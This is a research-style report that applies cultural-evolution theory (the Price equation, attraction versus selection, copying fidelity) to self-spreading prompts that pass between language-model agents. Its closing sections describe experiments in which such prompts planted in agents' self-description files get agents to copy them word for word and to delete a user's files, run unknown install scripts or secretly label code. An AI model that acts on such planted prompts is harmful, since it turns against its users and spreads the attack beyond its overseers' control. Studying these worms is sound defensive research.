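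w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(wᵢ, xᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δxᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the value of the property in item i, wᵢ is the number of descendants item i leaves, and Δxᵢ is the average x of those descendants minus xᵢ. A bar means an average over the population. Cov, the covariance, is positive if items with a high x tend to leave more descendants and negative if they tend to leave fewer. E is the average of wᵢΔxᵢ over all items, so each item's change counts in proportion to its number of descendants.

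In an invented example, half the whale messages in circulation have 40 words and half have 80, and busy agents prefer to pass on the short ones. Each retelling also moves a message's length halfway towards the agents' habitual 70 words.

| | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 words | 80 words |
| Retellings it leads to | 3 | 1 |
| Length of those retellings | 55 words | 75 words |

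The average message has 60 words and is retold twice. Dividing the covariance of −20 by two gives a selection effect of −10 words per round, and dividing the transmission term of +20 by two gives a transmission effect of +10 words. The two effects cancel, so the average stays at 60. Someone who tracked only the average length might conclude that neither effect was present.

Attraction, meaning a bias in how receivers change what they receive, belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The equation doesn't require copying or distinct types of items. Henrich and Boyd remark that it would apply equally well to the hydrogen atoms in the Andromeda galaxy. But it only describes a change. To predict where a population will end up, we have to add assumptions about which items leave descendants and how retelling alters them.

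### How far selection can push against one attractor

The following simple model is worked out here and does not come from the literature. Let a be the attractor, and suppose that each retelling keeps a fraction b of its parent's distance from it:

offspring = b × parent + (1 − b) × a.

The fraction b, called the retention, is 1 if retellings keep everything from the parent and 0 if they don't depend on the parent. In the message-length example, it was 0.5.

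Suppose also that selection shifts the parents' average by S in each round. In other words, if we count each message once for every retelling it leads to, the average is S higher than if we count each message once. Starting from a mean of m, the next mean is

m′ = b(m + S) + (1 − b)a.

The mean stops changing when m′ = m, which happens at

m = a + bS/(1 − b).

With S = 1, the results are:

| Retention b | Distance from the attractor at which the mean settles |
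|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Rebuilding therefore limits the effect of selection without cancelling it. The pull back to the attractor grows with distance while the push from selection stays the same, so the mean moves outwards until the two are equal. At b = 0.5, the mean settles one unit above the attractor, because in each round selection raises it to two and retelling halves that to one. Selection has no lasting effect only when b = 0. At b = 1, the mean keeps rising by S every round.

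If selection stops, the mean moves back toward the attractor. It loses 90% of the gain in about 22 rounds when b = 0.9 and in one round when b = 0.1.

Retention per hop can be high even when much of a difference is lost over a long chain. In the earlier example of positivity scores, 40% of a difference survived 50 hops. If every hop had the same effect, b would be about 0.982 and b/(1 − b) about 54. Selection that raised positivity by only 0.002 per hop, on a scale from −1 to 1, could then hold the average about 0.11 above the attractor.

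The model makes three assumptions that may well fail. One is that the pull is proportional to distance. Agents might instead let small oddities pass and correct only large ones, such as a whale's heart rate given as 9,000. The mean would then stop short of the value given by the formula.

It also assumes that S is constant, but selection depends on differences between messages, and rebuilding reduces those differences. If each retelling adds the same amount of random variation, and each extra unit of the property multiplies a message's descendants by the same factor, then S is proportional to the variance among messages, which settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − b²). Low retention then weakens selection as well as pulling messages back toward the attractor. The mean settles about 36 times as far from the attractor at b = 0.9 as at b = 0.5, compared with nine times in the table.

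Finally, the model has only one attractor.

### When there are several attractors

Suppose agents rewrite every whale message as either a news item or a personal appeal, including messages that fall between the two. Each retelling has a 1% chance of switching from one form to the other, and appeals lead to 10% more retellings than news items. This calculation is also this report's own, and the rates are invented. If p is the share of appeals, selection raises it to 1.1p/(1 + 0.1p), and then 1% of each form switches to the other. The share settles at about 90%, where the two effects balance.

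| Chance of crossing, each way | Share of the faster form in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 59% |

If appeals had no advantage in spreading, the two forms would end up equally common at any of these crossing rates except zero. With that advantage and a crossing rate of 1%, appeals would grow from 1% of messages to more than half in about 25 rounds.

Selection works well here even though each retelling may discard nearly all of its parent's wording. An appeal has a 99% chance of producing another appeal, while a news item has a 1% chance of producing one. The form's retention is the difference, 98 percentage points, compared with only 40 for the figure of two heartbeats. Strong attractors widen this gap because agents restore a slightly muddled appeal before it can drift towards news.

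By Sperber's third condition, the retelling copied very little from its parent, only one yes-or-no choice. But selection can still act on that choice if it affects how far the message spreads. Strong attractors can therefore behave like discrete inherited types, although selection can only favor forms that agents already tend to produce.

### Beliefs about the Moon

Henrich and Boyd built a model on this idea in reply to Sperber, Atran and Boyer. They imagine beliefs about the Moon on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the Moon is a conscious being whose movements express its wishes, and at 1 it is a big rock. People can hold mixed beliefs, such as that physics moves the Moon but its colour shows its mood, but they find these harder to think. A learner who encounters a mixed belief therefore ends up with one closer to 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold the original belief falls.

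Selection acts through the choice of whom to learn from. In the simulation, 200 people begin with beliefs spread evenly along the scale. Each learner moves half the distance to the nearer attractor, and people who believe the Moon is a rock are up to 5% more likely to be chosen as teachers. The threshold is at 0.6, so more people start on the side of believing the Moon is conscious.

Beliefs quickly gathered at the two ends. The rock belief then spread slowly, closely following the standard equation for competing replicators. The weak preference for certain teachers determined the final result, while the much stronger attractors determined only the options. Henrich and Boyd conclude that anyone who believes in several strong attractors has no grounds for rejecting models with discrete types.

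They suggest that sharecropping in Illinois may be a real case of such attractors. Land quality varies widely within communities, but the overwhelming majority of contracts split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. Simple ratios are easier to think about and remember.

Selection alone decides the outcome in the simulation because nobody who learns from a believer in the rock ever crosses to the other side of the threshold. The first row of the table above shows this case, in which the faster form takes over completely. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that attraction is probabilistic, so some learners will cross, and then both selection and attraction affect the result. The other rows of the table support their objection.

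Claidière and Sperber's second objection was that Henrich and Boyd had placed the favoured belief exactly at an attractor. Acerbi and Mesoudi, in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, explain this objection with the same example. If people instead most admired a mixed belief at, say, 0.7, the population would still end up at 1, because 0.7 lies on that side of the threshold. Selection would determine which attractor the population reached, but the attractor's position would determine what people finally believed. In Claidière and Sperber's own model of smoking, by contrast, strong enough selection kept the population away from the numbers that learners adjusted towards.

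Acerbi and Mesoudi slightly overstate the original model's result. They write that the whole population will converge on the belief that the Moon is a rock so long as at least one person starts on that side. This holds only if chance plays no part. Henrich and Boyd found that in small populations, or with very weak selection, chance could lead everyone to believe the Moon is conscious.

### Poor listeners and lossy learners

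Selection can also survive inaccurate transmission without several strong attractors. In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, there are two possible beliefs, and a learner misidentifies the belief behind someone's behaviour 20% of the time. If each learner has one teacher, the share q that holds the first belief changes to 0.6q + 0.2 each round, so a population that starts out unanimous is close to an even split within about five rounds.

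They then let each learner observe ten people and adopt whichever belief seems most common. In a unanimous population, the error rate falls from 20% to about 2%, for the same reason that listening to three people reduced mishearings of a word. Two populations that start with different beliefs can now stay different. If people who hold one belief are twice as successful, and learners prefer successful teachers, that belief spreads despite the errors.

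Following the majority provides this protection, but it also works against anything rare, so a single improved variant would have to overcome it. Henrich and Boyd concede that selection has to be about as strong as the remaining errors to produce adaptation, whereas very weak selection can be enough in genetics. They consider this a minor problem because cultural selection is often strong.

For this mechanism to work, agents would need to read several versions of a message before writing their own. They could do that in a shared channel, but not in a chain where each agent sees only one message.

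The third model has no distinct types and no exact copies. Everyone has some level of skill, for example at making arrows, and all N learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short of the teacher by α. Results also scatter randomly by an amount that depends on β, so a few lucky learners surpass the teacher. The average skill changes in each round by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

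Skill rises if the second part outweighs the first. This takes a little over 80 learners when the typical loss is five times β, and about 12,400 when it is ten times β. Random error helps because it occasionally produces a learner who does better than the teacher, so it matters whether learners all make the same mistakes. Henrich and Boyd expect no cumulative improvement where losses are large and people err in similar ways, as may be true of some religious beliefs.

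Agents that run on the same model might resemble that unfavourable case. The copying experiments suggested that a given model tends to miscopy the same passages each time, and if a thousand agents all make the same mistake, selection has little variation to act on.

However, this model leaves out part of what attraction theorists have in mind, because the loss α is the same for a beginner and a master. Retention is therefore complete, and skill can rise without limit. With a fixed attractor, the loss would grow as skill moved away from it. Combining the two models gives S = β ln N, since choosing the best of N learners raises the parents' average by that much. The mean would then settle at a distance of bS/(1 − b) from the attractor. This distance would grow slowly with population size, because going from 100 learners to 10,000 only doubles S.

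### Reproduction without replicators

Lewontin's three principles allow selection without copying, and these models show how it might work. Claidière and colleagues adapted their nested classification of evolutionary models from a scheme in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. They accept that selection can act on reproduction that falls short of replication, and that models that allow for this may better explain how complex culture accumulates.

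A child doesn't copy a parent's height, and no single unit passes it on, but tall parents tend to have tall children. Henrich and Boyd point out that geneticists model the evolution of traits like height without reference to discrete units. Biologists also had useful models of evolution long before they knew what DNA was.

The same reasoning applies when what spreads has a hidden form and a visible one. Learners can see how much game a hunter brings home, but they can only infer his beliefs about how long to pursue an animal. Henrich and Boyd show that selection favours such a belief in proportion to how much it affects the catch, and that mistaken inferences then enter through the transmission term. An agent's memory file and its messages are similarly related. A sentence in the file that never influences a message has no effect on whether the message spreads, so selection can act on it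 only if it happens to accompany something that does.

If most prompts turn out to be rebuilt, that would therefore count against memes more than against selection.

### Sorting a change into one term or the other

Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that the two camps have no real theoretical conflict. They treat pure preservation and pure reconstruction as the ends of a continuum, and think researchers should find out where each kind of culture falls on it. They also point out that the standard models had included something like attraction since 1985, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called guided variation. People adjust what they have learned, through trial and error or by thinking about it, and others then learn the adjusted version.

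Boyd and Richerson contrasted guided variation with content bias, in which people survey the existing variants and adopt the one they like best without altering it. Content bias depends on how much variety there is, so it does nothing in a population where everyone has the same variant, whereas guided variation still works there. Likewise, in the Price equation, the covariance is zero when every item has the same x, but the transmission term need not be.

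Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that had explicitly compared the two processes. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had people pass along stories with more and less disgusting content. Participants in some chains retold the stories from memory, while those in others chose which stories to read and pass on but couldn't change them. Disgusting material did better in both. By the end, the milder material had vanished from the chains that allowed only choice, but some of it survived in the retelling chains. Acerbi and Mesoudi take this as a sign that selection had the larger effect. The comparison is rough, because choosing a whole story and remembering parts of one are different tasks. The experiment also couldn't show which process would have the stronger effect if they favoured opposite kinds of material, because both favoured disgust.

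Outside such experiments, the same event can count as selection or as transformation, depending on the unit. Suppose one person has three ideas and another learns two of them unchanged. If the unit is a single idea, two were copied faithfully and the third was selected against. If the unit is the person's whole set of ideas, the set was transformed. The same ambiguity arises when an agent drops one sentence of a message and repeats the rest. Acerbi and Mesoudi see no single correct unit, and note that biologists also use several definitions of the gene.

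In Miśta's simulation of attractors, each item had five possible descendants, of which one was picked to survive. Miśta suggests reading the five as retellings of a story, of which a listener remembers the most appealing. Picking one is selection within each set of five. But every parent ended up with exactly one surviving descendant, so the covariance across parents is zero and the whole change falls into the transmission term. Similarly, if a model drafted five messages and sent one, the selection among drafts would look like part of a single act of rebuilding.

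The choice of unit doesn't make the question arbitrary, because some things are transmitted more faithfully than others at any level of detail. Parents nearly always give a baby an existing name unchanged, whereas few people retell *Cinderella* word for word. Acerbi and Mesoudi also describe a study by Lada Adamic and colleagues of short Facebook posts with instructions to copy and paste them by hand instead of sharing them automatically. About 11% of the copies contained a change, and the rest were exact. Some changes were clearly deliberate, as when conservatives turned a line about people who can't afford health insurance into one about government involvement in health care. These posts resemble self-spreading prompts, except that people copied them instead of language models.

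Acerbi and Mesoudi expect faithful copying where small errors ruin the result. Someone who gets one of the ten steps of a Windsor knot wrong ends up without a proper knot, and it's hard to tell from the result what went wrong. The nonsensical strings in some attacks on language models also depend on faithful copying, since hosts can't reconstruct them from general knowledge.

### Possible, but perhaps not important

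Attraction theorists can accept nearly all of this. Claidière and colleagues count selection as a special case of attraction and ask how much it explains in any particular case. They expect the answer to vary even between the sound and meaning of a single word. Children learn the sound of "dog" largely by imitation, so differences in how often variants get reproduced may matter a good deal. Selection probably matters less for the meaning, which children have to work out for themselves.

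In the example of appeals and news items, selection can have a real effect and still explain little of the final mix. Suppose appeals again lead to 10% more retellings, but 10% of their retellings now come out as news items, while only 1% of retellings of news items come out as appeals. Appeals settle at about 23% of messages. Without their advantage they would settle at 9%, so selection has more than doubled their share. But most messages are still news items, because of how agents retell them.

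Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, reject the suggestion that their theory just renames guided variation. They argue that the standard models treat biased changes as departures from faithful copying, and so as a source of cultural change, whereas these changes often keep culture stable. The Price equation tends to obscure this stabilizing effect when it is used to track only the average value of the items. In a population that has settled around its attractor, with no selection, the average doesn't move and both terms of the equation are zero, even though retelling constantly corrects random deviations that would otherwise scatter the items. We can measure these corrections by applying the equation to each item's squared distance from the attractor instead of the item's value.

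They also think the two schools ask different questions. Many researchers who use selection models want to explain how culture helped humans adapt to their surroundings, while attraction theorists want to know why cultural items take the forms they do, useful or not. One of their examples is opposition to genetically modified food on health grounds. One proposed explanation is that the technology clashes with an intuitive belief that each living thing has an inner essence, which would explain why people keep arriving at similar objections, whether or not those objections help them survive.

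Claidière and colleagues add that items can become well designed without any selection among them. If a preference evolved, repeated changes toward it will fit items to the minds that use them, as may have happened when portraits began to show sitters looking at the viewer. Language models might similarly rewrite a prompt in clear prose that other models follow easily. The prompt would then spread better after a retelling or two, even though no version had yet outcompeted another. This improvement would stop once the text reached the form the models tend to produce.

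Acerbi (2020) agrees that faithful transmission is technically a special case of attraction, but thinks the value of this generality depends on what one wants to explain. *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory* (2019) argues that cultural attraction theory has an all-embracing framework and some good case studies, but lacks the tools to build models of intermediate generality. Heintz, Blancke and Scott-Phillips (2019) reply in *Methods for studying cultural attraction* that the theory can supply such models, and they describe methods for building them.

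Researchers could measure the relative size of the two terms for agents. If the software logs every message and which messages each agent had read, they can count the retellings that each message led to and compare each retelling with its source. But it is hard to tell which message a retelling came from. An agent that has read six accounts of a whale's heart before writing its own may have drawn on one of them, several or none, and each possibility would divide the change differently between selection and transmission.

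## What it takes for improvements to accumulate

When host models turned every whale message into either a news item or an appeal, selection had only two forms to act on. It could make appeals common, but after that it had nothing left to improve. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called heredity limited when, as here, items can pass on only a few different states. They called it unlimited when the possible states far outnumber the items in any real population, as with DNA sequences.

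Suppose host models turn every whale message into one of ten standard messages. A message can then pass on only which of the ten it is. A few hundred messages will probably include all ten, and selection can only make the best one common. Suppose instead that a message has twenty parts, such as the heart rate, the nickname and the reason for saving the fact, and that host models rebuild each part separately in one of ten stable forms. There are now 10²⁰ possible messages, and a program that tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

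Selection can work without trying them all if each part affects the message's spread independently of the others. It can then improve the parts one at a time, with only 200 forms to try. Selection on each part works much like selection between appeals and news items, so an occasional error in one part doesn't undo the progress in another.

Improvements are harder to accumulate if the parts help only in combination. Suppose one combination of all twenty parts is retold twice as often as any other. It keeps its lead only if more than half of its retellings preserve every part.

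| Chance that each part keeps its form | Chance that all twenty do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

The best combination persists when each part is copied with 97% accuracy, but not with 95%. With 200 parts, each would need about 99.7% accuracy. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

The figure of 10²⁰ also assumes that any form of one part can be combined with any form of the others. If host models rewrite everything after the opening to match its style, for example by making the rest mournful when the opening is mournful, then the first part determines the other nineteen and only ten states remain.

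### Letters, words and tokens

Readers can preserve an arbitrary text by rebuilding its smallest units. Billy did this when he copied Tommy's misspelling in his own lower-case letters. Each letter has its own strong attractor, so the order of the letters survives.

To see how much this helps, suppose scribes make random errors that follow a bell curve, and a letter becomes a different letter once its shape is off by more than four times the typical error. If each scribe traces the shape on the previous page, the errors add up, and by the hundredth copy a given letter has about a 69% chance of being that far off. If each scribe recognises the letter and writes a fresh one, errors in shape don't carry over, and the chance that the letter changes at any point in the hundred copies is about 0.6%.

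According to Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, Dennett thinks traditions succeed when they consist of discrete types that people can easily tell apart, because people can then copy them faithfully. He calls this use of discrete types digitisation. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* makes a related proposal, that inexperienced learners copy movements accurately, largely regardless of what the movements are for.

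Tokens are units of this kind. A language model's internal calculations use continuous numbers, but each round ends with the software picking one whole token, and the next agent receives exactly that token. A token therefore can't gradually lose its shape through repeated copying, as a handwritten letter can. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens, so a prompt that host models repeat token by token has unlimited heredity.

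However, a model can still miscopy a passage made of discrete tokens. When it does, it usually substitutes another plausible token. The next agent has no way to recognise the substitute as an error, and will probably copy it as readily as the original. In this respect tokens are like the bases of DNA, where a mutation puts a valid base in the wrong position.

The larger the units a reader corrects, the fewer texts they can pass on unchanged. A reader who corrects individual words can pass on any sequence of familiar words, but may turn the nickname Quillop into "gallop". A reader who corrects whole sentences towards what they expect will also lose surprising claims made in ordinary words.

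A model that restates the gist of a message discards the order of its tokens and any advantage that depended on exact wording. An added reason for saving the message might survive, because the model can express it in other words. Heredity can even remain unlimited if the model keeps many separate claims, including the odd ones. But if the model shortens the message to a request to remember that whale hearts slow down on dives, selection has very few variants to act on.

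### The same retelling at different levels of detail

Whether a restated message counts as an accurate copy depends on how finely we describe it. Charbonneau and Bourrat call this the grain problem. They imagine learners whose versions of a trait scatter around the version they were shown. If a researcher sorts the versions into five narrow classes, a learner's version has a 33% chance of landing in the same class as the original. With no change in the learners' behavior, the chance rises to 68% with three wider classes, and to 95% if the researcher records only whether the trait is present.

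High fidelity at a fine grain of description implies high fidelity at a coarser one, but not the reverse. Potters who faithfully pass on the shade carnelian also pass on red, but potters who pass on red may use a different shade each time. Charbonneau and Bourrat accuse memeticists of exploiting this asymmetry. Dennett, for example, treats lasagne and ravioli as instances of a pasta meme. Copying looks faithful at that grain because people who learn to make pasta seldom make another kind of food by mistake. But if a researcher can always move to a coarser description when copying seems to fail, no observation can count against replication.

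Many researchers explain the success of human culture by saying that people transmit it with high fidelity. Charbonneau and Bourrat argue more generally that claims of high fidelity are incomplete until researchers specify the grain at which they measure it. Even if humans were more accurate than other animals at every grain, that would not yet explain anything and would itself need explaining.

Biologists largely avoid the problem of choosing a grain of description because genetic inheritance works through the same four bases nearly everywhere. *Grains of description in biological and cultural transmission* argues that biology has a privileged grain because organisms transmit genotypes, which map onto their visible traits. The token, which seems the obvious equivalent for language models, is the right grain for a prompt that works only in its exact wording but too fine for one that works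 in any paraphrase.

The hosts set the relevant grain for accumulation, which depends on whether retellings retain the differences that make some messages spread better than others. Researchers can find those differences by experiment, but a poor choice of grain could hide them. If they recorded only whether each message was about whales, every message in the example would look the same, and they would see no selection.

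### Whether accumulation needs accurate copying

According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, the prevailing view is that cumulative culture requires high-fidelity transmission, although some researchers doubt that it requires copying at all. Lewis and Laland (2012) tested the prevailing view with a simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*.

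Lewis and Laland tracked a group's stock of cultural traits, such as tools and techniques. Each group began with two of the ten simple traits it could invent from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented another of the ten, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland used the rate of loss to represent fidelity, because traits that people pass on accurately last longer.

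A complex culture built up only when at most half of the steps were losses, and much more built up at 40% than at 50%. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of how cumulative the culture was. The rate of combining traits explained 30%, and the rate of inventing new ones had no significant effect.

The threshold of one half is largely arithmetic. Every step other than a loss adds a trait, so the number of traits can keep growing only if less than half of the steps are losses. But Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and the loss rate still mattered most.

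Loss is also only one kind of inaccuracy. If an agent garbles a message while the earlier version stays in circulation, the result would count as a modification in the model, and modifications help culture build up. They can even protect against loss, because a line of traits that exists in several versions survives when one version disappears. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a population has to keep its gains, but not that each transmission has to be exact.

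Experiments with people suggest much the same. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) had ten chains of ten people make paper aeroplanes. Each person watched earlier members of the chain for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. On average, the first plane in a chain flew 2.3 metres and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. In a second experiment, the height of spaghetti towers rose from 34 to 53 centimetres, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

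Planes from the same chain looked only slightly more alike than planes from different chains (average ratings of 3.34 and 3.09 on a seven-point scale). Planes from different chains became more alike towards the end. Either the chains converged on good designs, or the builders had similar ideas about what a good plane looks like. In either case, much of the final shape didn't depend on the chain's first plane.

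The builders could watch each other, talk, inspect old planes and read how far each had flown, so the experiment can't show which of these they needed. *Is Imitation Necessary?*, a follow-up by the same researchers with 700 people in 70 small groups, found that people didn't always depend on the sources of information commonly thought essential. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to build baskets that would carry as much rice as possible. People who could only examine baskets made earlier in their chain copied them relatively inaccurately, but their baskets improved as much as those in chains with imitation or teaching. Teaching did lead to sturdier baskets.

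A basket can be copied quite inaccurately and still work, because many designs hold rice and a builder can see what each part is for. Other tasks, like tying a Windsor knot, leave little room for error. *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club*, discussing a book by Acerbi, adds the examples of building a seaworthy canoe and baking a decent macaron. These methods need to be transmitted accurately, as do the twenty parts that work only in combination.

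Accurate transmission can also make up for a lack of understanding. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of twelve positions. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two settings and their results. Over chains of five students, the average speed on the last try rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, with a maximum possible speed of about 154. Scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at around 4.5 out of 10.

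The settings were discrete units that any student could reproduce exactly, and they allowed 12⁴, or 20,736, different wheels. In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory of the wheel, but those chains improved no faster. Most theories were wrong or incomplete, and students who inherited one tended to explore only the settings it made seem relevant.

However, the students weren't guessing blindly, since, as Morin pointed out to Scientific American, they avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. *Beyond social learning* (2021) similarly argues that cognitive flexibility is as critical to cumulative culture as high-fidelity transmission.

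### Improvement without competition

The planes and wheels probably improved both because people imitated the best earlier designs (selection) and because they added ideas of their own (transformation). An experiment with baboons nearly isolates transformation.

In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014) showed baboons a touch screen with 16 squares, four of them red. After 0.4 seconds the red squares turned white, and the baboon had to touch the squares that had been red. It got food if at least three of its four choices were right. The four squares it touched, right or wrong, became the pattern for the next baboon. The researchers ran six of these chains, each with 12 baboons and 50 random starting patterns.

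The odds of success rose by about 16% with each baboon in a chain, or roughly fivefold from the first to the twelfth. The same animals got slightly worse on fresh random patterns, so they weren't simply improving with practice. The patterns in the chains had changed, and more and more of them consisted of four connected squares, as in Tetris, although such shapes make up only 6.2% of all possible patterns.

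Every pattern led to exactly one new pattern, so no pattern could become common by leaving more descendants than another. The improvement came from the baboons' mistakes, which tended to produce shapes that baboons find easier to reproduce. Inheritance still mattered, because different chains developed different kinds of structure. The connected shapes also became easier for the baboons as the chains went on, while connected shapes among the random patterns did not. This suggests that regularities across the whole set helped the baboons.

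*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes the patterns as evolving to be easier to copy. For a paper plane, that would be a side benefit at most, but for a self-spreading prompt it is a large part of success. Still, being easier to copy doesn't particularly help with the other things the prompt needs, such as a reason for an agent to pass it on.

One way to tell transformation from selection is to vary population size. Acerbi suggests in *A continuum of fidelity and selection* that transformation towards a common form may be less sensitive to population size than selection is. A larger population gives selection more variants to work with, whereas transformation needs only a single chain. With agents, researchers could also have every message retold exactly once. If messages improved as quickly under that rule as without it, selection among messages would not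 explain the improvement.

### When copying becomes perfect

Too much accuracy can also stop improvement, since a population in which every copy is exact produces no new variants. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied the effects of both too much and too little accuracy in very small language models that reproduce. Each model writes out a genome, a text containing a computer program. Other software runs the program, which trains a new model on the same text until the new model can write it out too. The software picks each character with some randomness, so the new genome sometimes contains errors.

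In the simplest version, about 14 of every 20 genomes were exact copies. All the errors in the others were fatal, because nearly any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, lines that the computer ignores. In one genome, the word "ever" in a comment came out as "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited the mistake.

Hintze next started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that copied itself exactly about 5.5% of the time. The models competed under a fixed limit on computing power, so those that needed little of it to train and copied themselves accurately left more working descendants. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying had risen to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the change, one that made the model slightly wider and one that raised its learning rate.

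Another lineage also carried instructions for a simple game where the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The instructions were 64 letters long, drawn from an alphabet of twelve, so there were about 10⁶⁹ possible versions. At every step, the experimental software scored 20 offspring on the game and continued from the best one that could reproduce. The first model handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly, and the lineage reached a perfect score at step 107.

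It improved this quickly because its program changed about four of the 64 letters in each offspring by design, while the rest of the genome stayed mostly intact. On average, 16 of every 20 offspring matched their parent outside those letters. Text that selection ignored was preserved less well. A short story in another lineage lost its title and 40% of its length within 300 steps, and 26 of the 100 facts in a third lineage changed over the same period.

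In a different arrangement, models passed on their weights directly, and a program altered a few of them each time. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the instruction that altered the weights. Models with this mutation took over because none of their offspring were defective, but every child was identical to its parent, so evolution stopped. Populations that neither died out nor stopped mutating improved only from 50% to between 57% and 60% on the block game.

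Hintze also trained a new model on samples generated by a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The new model learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but after training on two billion tokens it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance on standard tests. It could memorize the genome because the genome was a fixed text, but it had to rebuild its parent's general knowledge from examples.

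These are trained models, not prompts. Most of the lineages needed a new round of training for every generation, whereas a self-spreading prompt passes through host models whose weights stay the same. A prompt can't make its host a better copier, but it could become easier to copy, for example by getting shorter or losing the repetitive passages that models tend to miscopy. If software forwards a prompt character for character, it is in much the same position as Hintze's frozen populations. The best existing version can still spread at the expense of the others, but any better version has to come from a person or model that edits the text.

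## Experiments with self-spreading prompts

The closest equivalent to Hintze's experiments that uses prompts is Papadopoulos and colleagues' second test bed, in which agents meet in pairs and keep only their files. Their experiment with coding teams had left open whether a prompt could survive being passed on many times. When the first agent could message the whole team, it did much of the spreading itself. When it could message only one colleague, who then had to pass the idea on, few of the others adopted it.

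### Scoring spread and content separately

The first agent in a chain starts with a self-spreading prompt in its self-description file, which becomes part of its system prompt. It then meets several new agents, each in a separate session. Both agents in a session get ten turns to exchange messages, run commands and edit their own files. New agents normally start with the standard self-description file from OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents.

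After the session, a language model judge reads the new agent's files. It counts the agent as infected if the files contain material that would probably lead the agent to pass something on. The software then wipes the agents' contexts. Only the infected agents go on to the next hop, where the researchers divide a new batch of agents evenly among them. For example, if two agents out of ten were infected, each of the two meets five new agents.

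Some versions of a self-spreading prompt leave several descendants and others none, unlike in the rewriting chains, so selection can act. The share of new agents infected at each hop estimates p, the chance that one meeting passes the prompt on. In a large network, the number of infected agents grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than two if p is 50%.

Some of the prompts carried an ideology, such as concern for the welfare of AI systems, love of whales, or the dominance of one country, and the researchers separately measured whether it survived. They let each infected agent look through its files and then asked it questions meant to bring the ideology out. One question asked for help in arguing against a friend who thought China was superior. The judge scored the answers from 0 (no sign of the ideology) to 2 (clear support). In runs of up to ten hops, an agent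 with a low score could still go on to the next hop if its files held something it would probably pass on.

### Spreading while the content faded

Some prompts kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops, while others gradually lost it but infected new agents just as well as before.

One prompt began as a statement about AI rights and invited agents to join a chain of agents who recognise each other's worth. Several hops later, it no longer took a position on rights, but agents were still inviting others to join the chain. Another prompt began with American dominance and became a note about how agents depend on their computer's processor and operating system. A third began with the idea that AI is superior at deciding how to reach human goals. In a late version, the agent was mostly waiting for humans to set goals, and it described itself as resourceful and direct.

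Papadopoulos and colleagues give two explanations. Many new agents were reluctant to replace their standard self-description, so they merged the prompt with it, which added the phrase "resourceful and direct". Agents also retold the message in their own words, usually shortening it and often making it more acceptable to themselves.

The retelling fits attraction theory well, since the changes went in the same direction in several chains. But much of what survived came from the original prompt, including the invitation to join a chain. The paper also prints a closely related version of the American prompt that already told agents to check their processor and operating system, so the technical note may be a surviving fragment too. Some of the drift may therefore be selective loss, in which agents dropped the parts they objected to and copied the rest. Altering details of the original, as with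 the whale's heart rate, would show how much of the drift this explains.

Selection could also have contributed, because softened versions may have infected more new agents. The steady infection rates show no sign of a large advantage, but a small one would be hard to detect.

The researchers also moved the prompts from the coding teams into the chain, where agents lose their context. Two of the six ideologies failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale prompts lasted only a few hops. The other three spread for ten hops, but the agents' ideology scores were low and tended to fall. These prompts still led agents to write files that kept the chain going, although nobody had designed or selected them to survive a loss of context.

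### Exact copies, and where agents kept them

Most of the prompts that kept their content over many hops instructed the reader to reproduce at least part of the text word for word. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to overwrite their self-description with the text. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 were more reluctant, so the prompts that worked on them relied on additional files, which the agents also shared verbatim.

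The researchers then tested four prompts that called for an action instead of a belief. The actions were saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly labelling computer code, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four prompts included an instruction to copy them exactly, and agents usually complied. The infection rate dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. The drop occurred mostly because agents merged the prompt with their standard self-description.

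How well these prompts spread depended heavily on where the infected agent had saved them:

| Where the spreading agent kept the prompt | Share of infected agents | New agent infected | Failed because of the spreading agent | Failed because of the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description file, put there by the researchers | first agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Self-description file, put there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
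| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

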